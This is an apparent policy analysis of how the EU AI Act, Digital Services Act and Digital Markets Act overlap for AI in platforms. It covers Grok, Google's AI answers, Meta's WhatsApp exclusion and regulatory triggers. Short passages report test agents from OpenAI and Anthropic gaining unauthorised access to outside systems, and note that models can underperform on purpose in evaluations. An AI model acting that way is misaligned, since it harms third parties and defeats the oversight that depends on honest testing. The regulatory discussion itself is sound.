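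Google could therefore study wrong medical answers in its yearly DSA assessment of Google Search and rely on that work under the AI Act. It could not safely rely on that assessment for the risk that Gemini might escape human control, because the DSA's list of harms does not mention loss of control. The code of practice for general-purpose models does list it, as a systemic risk that providers must assess.

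The recital leaves several practical questions open:

- **Legal force.** The presumption appears only in a recital. Article 55, which contains the stricter duties for models, does not mention it.
- **Other uses of the model.** The recital applies to the extent that a model is embedded in a designated service. Google probably cannot use an assessment of Google Search to cover the Gemini app or the developers who build products on Gemini.
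- **Different companies.** If a social network licenses a model from another developer, the social network makes the DSA assessment. It is unclear whether the developer can rely on it.
- **New risks.** The recital does not specify who has to identify a risk that the DSA misses, or how quickly the presumption then ends.
- **Poor assessments.** On a literal reading, the presumption arises because the DSA applies to the service, even if the company's assessment ignored the model.

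Hacker and colleagues argue that the presumption makes sense only if companies study how a model and a platform affect each other. Suppose Gemini gets one medical question in 1,000 badly wrong, which might look acceptable in a laboratory test. If each of Google Search's 364 million EU users asked one medical question a month and read the AI answer, 364,000 would get bad advice every month. Testing the model alone would not show how many people its errors reach, and a review of the search engine would not catch those errors if it treated AI answers as a minor feature.

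The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amends the AI Act, reinforces the DSA's priority by making DSA risk assessments, risk reduction and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing AI in designated services. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The DSA staff may ask for the AI Office's opinion but do not have to.

### Grok on X

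Grok is a chatbot from the American company xAI, which is in the same group as the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have Grok alter photographs of real people by typing a short request. People used it to turn photographs of children into sexualised images. Citing the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at at least 23,000.

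Grok produced the images, and X gave them a large audience within the same service. Without Grok, users would have needed another tool to make them. Hacker and colleagues call the case a nearly perfect example of the risks that arise when a company embeds AI in a large platform.

In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems under the DSA, which classes X as a very large online platform. The AI Act was of little use then, because the Commission could not yet enforce the rules for general-purpose models and the Act did not explicitly ban the images at issue. The DMA did not apply because X is not a gatekeeper.

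Even with full enforcement powers, the Commission might have found the AI Act's systemic-risk duties hard to apply. Hacker and colleagues note that image models well behind the frontier can also produce fake nudes, so it is hard to call the risk specific to the most advanced models. The DSA avoids this problem because its list of systemic risks covers illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to children, whatever technology is involved.

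Vergnolle found that none of the three yearly risk assessments X had published under the DSA mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or one of its "related systems", and that X had to assess it either way. This argument looks stronger for Grok than for ChatGPT's ordinary conversations, because users could ask Grok for images on X and share them there. The argument does not automatically extend to Grok's separate app.

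The omission also shows the danger of applying recital 118 literally. X was subject to the DSA's risk-management rules throughout, so xAI could have claimed a presumption of compliance for a model that X had never assessed. A more sensible reading would apply the presumption only if the DSA assessment had already covered the model.

The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, nearly a year after the Commission began it. That is not unusually long. The Commission took about ten months to issue preliminary findings against Stripchat. It took 31 months to do so in a case about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

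The Digital Omnibus has since added a direct ban to the AI Act, effective 2 December 2026. Companies may not offer AI systems intended to create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. It cannot apply to images Grok made in January, but it would apply if xAI offered such a system now.

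Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed another rule when it had not fully enforced the DSA. The DSA does seem sufficient for Grok on X. The ban's main benefit is that it also covers small services, because it has no compute or user threshold. It applies to a "nudification" app with 50,000 users, which is too small to qualify as a very large platform.

### Who supervises AI inside a platform

Before the Omnibus, national authorities were responsible for much of the supervision of finished AI systems, while the AI Office dealt mainly with models. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The new Article 75(1) gives the AI Office exclusive power to enforce the AI Act for two groups of systems.

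One category consists of systems, such as the Gemini app, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on a model from another company in the same corporate group. There are exceptions for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI used in critical infrastructure and the courts, and some systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

The other group consists of AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large platform or search engine, including Google's AI answers, Grok on X and ChatGPT. Who made the underlying model does not matter, and the exceptions do not apply.

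If a hotel chain built a booking assistant on Gemini, Google would answer to the AI Office for the model, but a national authority would supervise the assistant because Google did not build it. If Zalando built a shopping assistant on Gemini and put it in its online shop, the AI Office would supervise the assistant because the shop is a very large platform.

The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, demand access to its AI systems and make the company's promises legally binding. To force a company to cooperate, it can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or up to €5 million a day for a company with a yearly turnover of €36.5 billion. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months.

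The Commission normally has five years after an infringement ends to impose a fine. In October 2026 it proposed that any of six investigative steps would restart this period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). It planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

The Commission now enforces all three laws against Google, but the Omnibus allows it to use information collected under the AI Act in a DSA case, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. If the AI Office obtained internal Google tests that showed frequent errors in medical answers, the DSA staff could not rely on them without Google's consent and would have to request them again under the DSA. This rule protects the company's rights of defence but slows joint supervision.

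The DMA has its own forum for coordination. Article 40 creates a high-level group of up to 30 members, which the Commission chairs. Its members come from five areas of regulation:

- telecommunications, through the Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications
- data protection, through the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board
- competition, through the European Competition Network
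- consumer protection, through the Consumer Protection Cooperation Network
- audiovisual media, through the network of national media regulators

The group advises the Commission on how the DMA interacts with other rules, and it must meet at least once a year. It is well suited to discussing the privacy of shared search data because the data-protection authorities are members. But it cannot decide cases, and the boards of national authorities that help apply the DSA and the AI Act have no seat on it under Article 40. It is therefore less suited to a case like Grok, which involves the DSA and the AI Act but not the DMA.

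### Whether fines add up

Each law has its own maximum fine, and no rule sets a combined limit. The AI Act's limit of 3% rises for banned practices. For these practices, the AI Office can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package*, a summary by the law firm ECIJA.

Suppose a platform with a turnover of €20 billion offers an image generator that breaches the new ban, and the platform also failed to assess the generator's risks as the DSA requires. The maximum fines would be €1.4 billion under the AI Act and €1.2 billion under the DSA, for a total of €2.6 billion, or 13% of turnover.

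The Commission could not impose both maximums without considering the total penalty. The EU law principle of *ne bis in idem* protects a person or company from being tried or punished twice for the same offence. In its 2022 judgment on bpost, the Belgian postal company, the Court of Justice allowed an exception when two authorities pursue the same conduct under laws with different aims. For it to apply, the company must be able to foresee the overlap, the authorities must coordinate and act close together in time, and the total penalty must match the seriousness of the conduct.

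The Omnibus similarly requires authorities to take account of earlier fines on the same provider for the same conduct, so that the total is proportionate. If the platform had already received a final DSA fine of €800 million, the AI Office would have to consider that amount when setting its own fine, but no formula determines how much to deduct. The text refers to fines imposed "through a final decision", so it is unclear whether a fine still under appeal would count.

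The outcome also depends on whether the conduct is the same. A platform could argue that the AI Act and DSA cases both punish it for releasing an unsafe image generator. The Commission could reply that offering a banned system and failing to assess a platform's risks are separate acts. If one case against Google concerned the ranking of its flight service and another concerned wrong medical answers, the facts would be different, so the Commission could fine Google for both.

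## Finding what no trigger catches

A product can be powerful or popular and still fall outside the stricter duties. A reader can check by asking first whether training the model behind the product took more than 10^25 FLOP, and then whether the Commission has designated the service that people use. The two answers place the product in one of six cells.

| | No designated service | Very large platform or search engine only | Gatekeeper's core platform service |
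|---|---|---|---|
| **Model above 10^25 FLOP** | Llama 3.1 405B, as a download | ChatGPT | AI answers in Google Search |
| **Smaller model, or none** | ESM3 | Wikipedia | Booking.com |

Llama 3.1 405B is a 2024 Meta model with downloadable parameters. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, puts its training compute at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI and Google do not publish their models' training compute, so placing ChatGPT and Google Search in the top row is an inference.

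The last step is to ask whether the duties in that cell address the harm. ChatGPT's cell combines the AI Act and the DSA, but many of its conversations may fall outside the DSA. Llama 3.1 405B is now far behind the best models, but the AI Act still presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. The DSA covers Grok on X because of the size of X's audience, although people mainly complained about Grok's ability to alter photographs.

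The grid also leaves out how heavily people or businesses depend on a product, what an agent does on other companies' services, and how a company uses a model before releasing it.

### A companion app on a small model

Suppose a company trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and uses it to run a companion app, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. Training takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fourteenth of the AI Act's threshold. The app has 12 million users in the EU, who talk to it for an hour a day on average.

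The app is well below the DSA's threshold of 45 million users, but growth alone would not bring it under the stricter duties. If it only holds private conversations, it would not be a search engine or an online platform even with 60 million users, because it neither searches the web nor spreads its users' content to the public. If people could publish characters for others to talk to, that feature might qualify as an online platform, but the Commission would probably count only the people who used it, as it did with WhatsApp's channels.

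The company still has to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Article 5 of the AI Act also bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies to companies of any size, but a regulator has to build a case against a particular app. A very large platform, by contrast, has to look for risks to its users' mental health every year.

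Lawmakers left this gap in the AI Act deliberately, reserving the stricter model duties for the most advanced models. The DSA's definitions predate ChatGPT, so the gap there looks more like an oversight.

The Commission could try to designate the model partly for its reach, using the criteria in Annex XIII, but the case would be weak for a model so far from the frontier. It can also add uses to the AI Act's high-risk list, but only in fields the list already covers, such as education and employment, and companionship is not one of them. The ban in Article 5 is therefore the most useful existing power, at least against the worst apps.

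### Businesses that depend on a model's interface

Many companies use AI models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. Suppose 15,000 EU businesses use one model's API to build products that reach 50 million people, while the developer's own app has 2 million EU users.

The DSA's stricter duties do not apply to the developer because its API returns answers privately to its customers' software and its app is too small. The DMA does not list AI models among the services it covers. The AI Act does apply, and its stricter duties, which concern the model's safety, follow if the model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The Act also requires the developer to give its customers technical information about the model, but not to keep selling them access or to charge a fair price.

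A start-up that sells a legal assistant built on this model could therefore lose its business if the developer tripled its prices, or blocked the start-up and launched a rival product. The more easily the start-up could switch models, the less protection it needs. The developer would have little power over it if it could move to another model in a week, but moving would be much harder if it had spent a year testing its product on one model for use in courts.

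ICLE argues that barriers to entry for AI developers have proved lower than authorities expected, partly because smaller and synthetic data sets have reduced the need for huge private ones. Lower barriers make it more likely that a start-up can find another supplier, but they don't show how much switching would cost. There appear to be no public data on how many EU businesses rely on a single model provider.

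This gap was an oversight when lawmakers wrote the DMA, because few businesses then depended on a general-purpose model. The Commission's April 2026 review left the DMA's list of services unchanged, so the gap is now closer to a choice. The designations of AWS and Azure may help businesses that buy access to models through those clouds, if the Commission treats the models as part of the cloud service. They would not help businesses that buy directly from the developer.

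Competition law is the other option, but it requires proof that the developer is dominant. The Commission has generally considered dominance unlikely when a company's market share is below 40%. A developer with 30% of the market could therefore cut off the legal start-up without much risk of an antitrust case.

### Why the WhatsApp case used competition law

Competition law can fill a gap in the DMA when a dominant company shuts out other businesses. The clearest example is a dispute about access to Meta's WhatsApp. The Commission used Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits abuse of a dominant position, even though Meta was already a gatekeeper and WhatsApp a designated core platform service.

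Until January 2026, people could message ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia inside WhatsApp. The assistants connected through the API that businesses use to talk to their customers. In October 2025, Meta changed its terms to exclude all general-purpose assistants except its own from 15 January. In March it let them back for a fee, but the EU's competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the fee was too high for competitors to sustain.

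On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days. According to its announcement, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta appeared to have been dominant in consumer communication apps since at least January 2023 and to be abusing that position. The order applies until the Commission decides the case or until June 2029, whichever comes first.

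Meta argued that assistants did not need WhatsApp, that the load on its systems justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored real access. The Commission rejected all three arguments, according to MLex. Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that Meta planned to appeal and objected that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid product for free. That is a reasonable complaint about who benefits, but the order also protects small companies that could not afford the fee.

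None of the DMA's duties clearly fitted this conduct:

- Article 7 makes WhatsApp exchange messages with other messaging services. The European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability* page describes a duty to connect the "basic functionalities" of such services. An AI assistant that wants an account on WhatsApp is not asking for that.
- Article 6(12) requires fair terms of access for business users, but only to app stores, search engines and social networks.
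- The ban on self-preferencing concerns how a gatekeeper ranks products. Meta had removed its competitors altogether.

*Reaching tipping point*, an article by the law firm Hausfeld, suggests that the seriousness and urgency of the case may explain the choice. Urgency cannot be the whole explanation, because the DMA also allows interim measures. But those measures require an apparent breach of a DMA duty, so the lack of a suitable duty looks like the more important reason.

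Competition law covers more kinds of conduct than the DMA but requires more proof. To issue its interim order against Meta, the Commission had to define a market and make a preliminary case for dominance, abuse and irreparable harm. The DMA's duties apply to a gatekeeper without any of these steps. The order came nearly eight months after Meta announced its policy and almost five months after the exclusion began. It was only the second interim antitrust order under the current rules, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

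The gap is mostly deliberate. ICLE calls the DMA's duties a "condensed restatement" of issues from earlier antitrust cases, so a new practice will often fall outside them. In its April review, the European Commission said it might rely on competition law for new practices and gave the WhatsApp case as an example.

The Commission could also close this gap without a new law. Article 12 of the DMA allows it, after a market investigation, to extend a duty from one kind of core platform service to another by delegated act, so it could apply the duty of fair access to messaging services. Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* notes that such an investigation does not prevent the Commission from also bringing an antitrust case. Doing both seems sensible, since an antitrust order can protect competitors now and the extended duty could prevent the next dispute.

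### Agents that act on other companies' services

An AI agent can cause harm on services that its provider does not own. Suppose a small company builds an AI travel agent on a model it licenses from a large developer. To arrange a trip, the agent reads the customer's email, compares flights on three websites, books a hotel and pays through a bank. It then sends the customer's passport details to a fraudulent site.

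If the model was trained using more than 10^25 FLOP, its developer has to manage the risks of using it in agents. But the small company that chose the agent's tools and decided when it must ask for approval has no comparable duties unless the agent's purpose is on the AI Act's high-risk list, and booking holidays is not. The DSA does not treat the agent as a platform merely because it visits platforms. The agent may be a virtual assistant under the DMA, but a small company will not be a gatekeeper.

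Computation used after training adds to an agent's capability, so regulators could set a second compute threshold for AI in use. Osogami gives several reasons this would be hard to apply. The results of one run can be stored and reused in another, so it is unclear where a run begins and ends. Several people can run copies of the same agent, which raises the chance that one copy finds a harmful shortcut. Some agents may also keep learning while they work, which blurs the line between training and use.

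Osogami would regulate agents by how many actions they take without human intervention. If experience showed that sequences of up to 100 actions carried very low risk, an agent could take 101 before a person had to step in. Regulators could raise the limit as evidence accumulated. An agent's provider can record its actions, but nobody can observe all their effects.

The number of actions is also an imperfect proxy. A programming agent may take thousands of harmless steps, while the travel agent can send a passport to a criminal in one. A developer could also combine 50 steps in one script and count them as a single action. Osogami's position paper is about catastrophic risks from much more capable agents, and its argument fits those risks better than fraud or mistaken bookings.

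Lawmakers partly accounted for agents by including autonomy and access to tools among the criteria for designating a model, but they overlooked the company that turns a model into an agent. If the Commission designated the model, the new duties would fall on its developer, who may not know about the travel company. Ansari cites research proposing voluntary guidance for such companies before direct regulation, and the Commission could issue guidance without changing the Act.

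### Models that a company has not released

The duties described so far mostly concern products that people can already use. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. This raises the question of whether the AI Act applies to a model before release.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as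 probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, though *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* explains that this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

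Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises Euronews's reporting on both sides of the dispute. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an agent into service because the agent escaped a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

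If the model was entirely new, Scannell has the stronger argument on the wording. The exemption depends on whether a model is on the market and does not mention the effects of a failed test. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but that gives the Commission limited help, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial to gather data, and an accident is not obviously a trial.

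The Commission's case would be stronger if the company was testing a new version of a model already on the EU market. The Commission's guidelines treat later versions from the same large pre-training run as one model, so the company could hardly argue that the model had not reached the market. The Commission might also argue that the incident exposed poor risk management or security affecting models the company had already released.

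Using an unreleased model is different from testing it. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, lets its engineers use it for their daily programming from March and releases it in September. For those six months of use, the model is above the compute threshold and has no outside users. Recital 97 of the AI Act excludes some purely internal uses from the model rules, but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The developer could argue that its engineers were still doing research. If all of them worked in California, the Commission would also have to show a connection to the EU.

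Ansari cites a finding that the Act covers AI systems used inside a company, with only narrow exceptions, but notes that the practical duties for these systems remain undeveloped. The Commission could partly address this by revising its guidelines to specify when internal use stops being research. It could also open a case and let the EU courts decide. It has the procedures to open one because the rules on evaluating models and imposing fines entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

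Lawmakers deliberately exempted research, but they probably did not expect a test to harm outsiders. Scannell said the law "never envisaged" such problems. Other laws still apply to a company's research. Bot Mutiny reports that a non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

Lawsuits do not help regulators find incidents that companies keep quiet. When the AI Office's scientific panel discussed the problem on 9 October, its experts were concerned that many incidents might go unreported. Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* lists reporting serious incidents among the duties for models with systemic risk. If the research exemption covers a test, that duty probably does not apply to it either, and the AI Office would have to rely on the company to report incidents voluntarily.

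## Choosing between capability, reach and firm size as the trigger

The AI Act could have given reach a much larger role. Drafts from the autumn 2023 negotiations between the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, set stricter duties for very capable models and for general-purpose AI systems used at scale. A chatbot with modest capabilities could have faced extra duties solely because it had many users.

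### How compute became the AI Act's threshold

Parliament had taken the broadest position. In June 2023 it voted for duties on every "foundation model" (then a common term for a general-purpose model), regardless of risk category, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). Spain, which held the Council's presidency, sought a compromise and on 17 October circulated a paper with possible "landing zones", Euractiv reported. A week later the two sides seemed close to agreeing on tiers but had not defined a "high impact" model, as Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) noted.

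France and Germany were then among the governments opposing stricter rules for high-impact models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. Italy joined them, and the three proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were young companies trying to compete with American developers.

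A later compromise, set out in a note from the Council of the EU (2023), would have identified models with systemic risk by their training compute and number of business users, and let the Commission specify technical details afterwards. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December (Data Protection Report's *The EU's AI Act* (2023)). Compute became the only number that creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities, but the Commission still weighs user numbers as a further criterion when it designates a model itself.

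France, Germany and Italy had opposed regulating these models at all, but Wikborg Rein points out that the deal covered them anyway. The three governments still got some of what they wanted, since most general-purpose models received only light duties and providers could use codes of practice to show compliance.

The EU probably chose compute as a trigger for practical reasons. A developer knows how much computation it has used before its model has any users. The DSA, adopted a year earlier, already regulated large services by their audience. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP also kept the number of covered models small. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) found that by July 2024 only one model available in the EU had an officially reported figure above the threshold, although outside estimates added a few more.

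### Five tests of a good trigger

California later faced a similar choice. Its governor vetoed a bill on advanced AI in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends starting from the purpose of the law. Lawmakers who want to protect start-ups can exempt companies with few employees. If they fear that people will misuse a model, they can look at its results in tests of dangerous capabilities. If they fear large-scale disruption, they can count the model's users.

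A trigger that fits the purpose can still fail in practice. Bommasani and colleagues ask when the quantity it relies on becomes known, how easily anyone can measure it and whether outsiders can check it. They cite an earlier AI law in New York that let companies decide whether it covered them. When a company disclosed nothing, outsiders could not tell whether it was breaking the law or was not covered. Heim and Koessler add that a trigger should be difficult to circumvent and should fall mainly on companies that can afford to comply.

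These concerns reduce to five tests, applied below to capability measured directly, training compute, reach and firm size.

| Test | Capability in evaluations | Training compute | Reach | Firm size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tracks the harm** | Well for misuse | Loosely | Well for mass exposure | Well for market power, loosely for dangerous models |
| **Known before the harm** | Only once a model exists | Yes, even before training | Only after release | Yes, from accounts and budgets |
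| **Hard to game** | No, a model can underperform on purpose | Fairly, apart from techniques such as distillation | Fairly, but counting methods leave room | Fairly, if the law counts the whole corporate group |
| **Stays valid as technology changes** | Tests go out of date quickly | Weakens as training methods improve | Yes, for a given kind of service | Longer than compute, but industry spending rises |
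| **Spares small firms** | No | Mostly, but less as computation gets cheaper | Usually, though a small firm can have a popular app | Yes |

The triggers most closely tied to harm can usually be measured only late. Rules on how to choose training data make little sense if a developer learns only after release that they apply. Compute and firm size are known early but are weaker indicators of danger.

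Besides the problem of timing, a trigger based on measured capability would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities in their models, since finding one would bring stricter duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, consider this especially harmful because the public depends on developers' own research to learn what their models can do. Heim and Koessler add that testers struggle to prove that a model lacks an ability, since a small change in the wording of a question can change the model's answer.

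### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler treat compute as an indirect proxy for risk rather than a measure of it. More compute improves a model's predictions, better predictions tend to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Each link is imperfect, so compute can be a crude proxy for risk even if every link is fairly strong. For illustration, if the correlation at each link were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between the two would be about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

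They conclude that lawmakers should match the cost of a duty to the quality of the measure that triggers it. A crude measure can justify asking a developer to notify the regulator and test its model. The test results should then determine which expensive safeguards the model needs, and the developer should be able to drop precautions that prove unnecessary. Similarly, American environmental regulators first measure the concentration of a contaminant and carry out a full risk assessment only if it is too high.

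Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues for such a filter on practical grounds. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, by which time someone could already have stolen it. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, and each does only one or two a year, so compliance costs little compared with the model itself.

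The AI Act mostly follows this design. Its notification and testing duties fit it well, but its duty to reduce systemic risks goes further than Heim and Koessler think compute alone can justify. They suggested the code of practice could solve this by scaling safeguards to test results.

With a filter of this kind, testing can correct only the mistake of catching a harmless model. The provider can show during testing that the model is harmless, whereas a dangerous model below the threshold is never tested unless somebody notices it. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024 that outperformed many leading models in mathematics and programming. They think it almost certainly fell below 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the vetoed Californian bill.

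Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. They recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. The following year, Ball and Ramakrishnan cited estimates of 10% to 20% for all later training. The EU's broader count is better suited to this change, but it still excludes the compute a model uses to answer each request. Belfield acknowledged that his proposals would be much less attractive if scaling stopped working or training methods improved greatly. In 2025, Caputo saw growing evidence that the era of ever-larger pre-training runs was ending.

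The weaker the link between compute and risk becomes, the more the filter argument depends on the Commission's power to designate smaller models.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies at the frontier instead of trying to determine which models are dangerous. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers. Regulators can approve a pill as a product because what its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory does not normally make it riskier. With banks, regulators supervise the company because poor management can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight.

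Some dangers do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor a company's AI. A developer might also have a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. Each could pass its own tests, but together they could help someone make a weapon.

A company-based law would also avoid the question of when an updated model becomes a new one. The developer could report regularly on everything it is training, storing or offering, and report major changes as they happen. Because the duties would apply to the developer, it would matter much less whether a model was on the market. This would be useful in the EU, where lawyers and the Commission disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

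One sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A start-up with a $50 million budget would have no duties under it, however capable its model.

Companies could try to avoid the trigger by spreading their spending across subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already look behind corporate structures in banking and labour law, and that such attempts would be obvious in an industry with so few leading developers. The DMA already treats a whole corporate group as one undertaking, which supports their point.

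Deciding which spending counts could cause more trouble. The sample text refers to models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", a phrase that leaves much room for legal dispute. A company could also describe part of its AI budget as cloud infrastructure or ordinary product development. A spending threshold would therefore have some of the same measurement problems as a compute threshold.

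Bommasani and colleagues are more sceptical of triggers based on company characteristics. The Chinese developer DeepSeek showed that a relatively small company can build an influential model, and OpenAI and Anthropic also looked small by headcount in 2025. A threshold based on total revenue, meanwhile, could cover a large carmaker that was only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending would exclude the carmaker but still miss a small developer like DeepSeek.

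Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer for that case. Their approach is persuasive as a way to supervise the largest developers but weak as the only trigger, because dangerous abilities do become cheaper to reproduce.

### Reach and integration

Hacker and colleagues base their analysis on how harm spreads. They argue that systemic risk can come from one model that many organisations use, from several models that fail in the same way, from AI inside a large platform, or from AI inside institutions such as banks and courts. None of these risks requires the most advanced model.

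When several lenders share a model, its errors can shut people out of the market. Suppose a million creditworthy people each apply to five lenders, and each lender wrongly rejects 2% of them, making 100,000 wrong rejections in total. If the lenders use five models whose errors are unrelated, the chance that all five reject a given person is 0.02^5, or about three in a billion, so practically everyone gets a loan somewhere. If all five lenders use the same model and it makes the same mistakes each time, the total number of wrong rejections is unchanged, but 20,000 people get no loan at all.

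The same example shows a weakness in using reach as a trigger. The shared model has five business customers, far below the 10,000 in the AI Act's annex, and perhaps no registered end users. It matters because the lenders use it for credit scoring. The AI Act addresses this by listing credit scoring as a high-risk use, regardless of the model's size or reach.

Triggers based on use also have drawbacks. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI involved in important decisions about consumers. They argue that its definition of a decision was so broad that a small business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. The AI Act limits this problem by listing specific uses, but the list can omit new ones such as companionship.

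Reach works much better as a trigger for harms that grow with the audience, such as false election information in a popular chatbot, than for harms that need only one user. A model that gave useful help with a biological weapon could be dangerous with only 1,000 users if one of them was a terrorist, so a regulator that waited for a large audience could act too late.

### Autonomy

Osogami would base the trigger on the number of actions an agent takes without human intervention. Before releasing an agent, a developer would tell the regulator which actions it can take, how many it may take in a row, and what evidence shows that shorter sequences are safe. An agent that controls machinery could have a lower limit than one that writes reports. If several agents worked together, their actions would count jointly, so a developer could not stay below the limit by dividing a long task among ten agents.

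Unlike the other triggers, this proposal measures how many actions a model can take without supervision. A modest model that can act a thousand times unsupervised may do more damage than a stronger one that only answers questions. The proposal also requires very little knowledge of the agent's surroundings, whereas many older safety methods require the agent or its designers to recognise a dangerous situation.

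The weak point is the step from a safe length to a slightly longer one. Suppose that each extra action adds a 0.01% chance of serious harm, too little for tests of one more action to reveal. After 1,000 extra actions, the chance of serious harm would be about 10%. Osogami would require evidence at each length, so the records would eventually reveal a common harm, but they might not reveal the risk of a rare catastrophe before it happened. Osogami also admits to having no solution for agents that combine by chance to cause harm.

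An autonomy limit is easier to defend as a duty than as a trigger. If it were a trigger, a company's legal status would depend on its customers' settings, because customers can change how much freedom an agent has from one day to the next. Regulators could instead require developers to set such a limit and keep records when they exceed another threshold or when the agent is put to certain risky uses.

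### Whether each trigger answers a different question

The best defence of three separate triggers is that dangerous capability, mass exposure and market power cause different harms, and a product can cause one without the others. A protein-design model with few users might help someone make a weapon. Wikipedia could expose millions of people to a false claim without having an advanced model or selling anything. Booking.com can hurt a hotel by changing its terms, even if all its information is accurate.

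AI companies provide examples too. Yasar and colleagues cite a 2023 report that Microsoft threatened to cut off at least two customers from its search index for using the data to build their own AI tools. Neither testing Microsoft's models for dangerous abilities nor studying how its search engine affects elections would have helped those customers.

The harms are separate, but they affect one another. Heim and Koessler note that people are likely to use a more capable model more widely and rely on it more heavily, so capability can lead to exposure. Safety duties can also strengthen large companies if smaller rivals cannot afford them. Ball and Ramakrishnan give this as one reason for setting a high spending threshold. A legislator who considers only dangerous capability could therefore increase large companies' market power.

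Separate laws make sense when the harms need different remedies and different expertise. Expertise in biological weapons is little help in a dispute over hotel rankings, and an order to share search data does not prevent hackers from using an AI model. A separate DMA is clearly justified on this basis, because its duties towards other businesses hardly overlap with the risk assessments in the AI Act and the DSA.

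The case for keeping the AI Act and the DSA apart is weaker when both apply to the same harm in the same product. Hacker and colleagues report that the code of practice for general-purpose models specifies four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

They see some overlap between the AI Act's systemic risks and the DSA's risk categories, but only in harmful manipulation. A company might therefore study how its chatbot could mislead voters to comply with both laws, while its work on loss of control would mostly be for the AI Act. Both laws use the term "systemic risk", but they duplicate less work than the shared term suggests.

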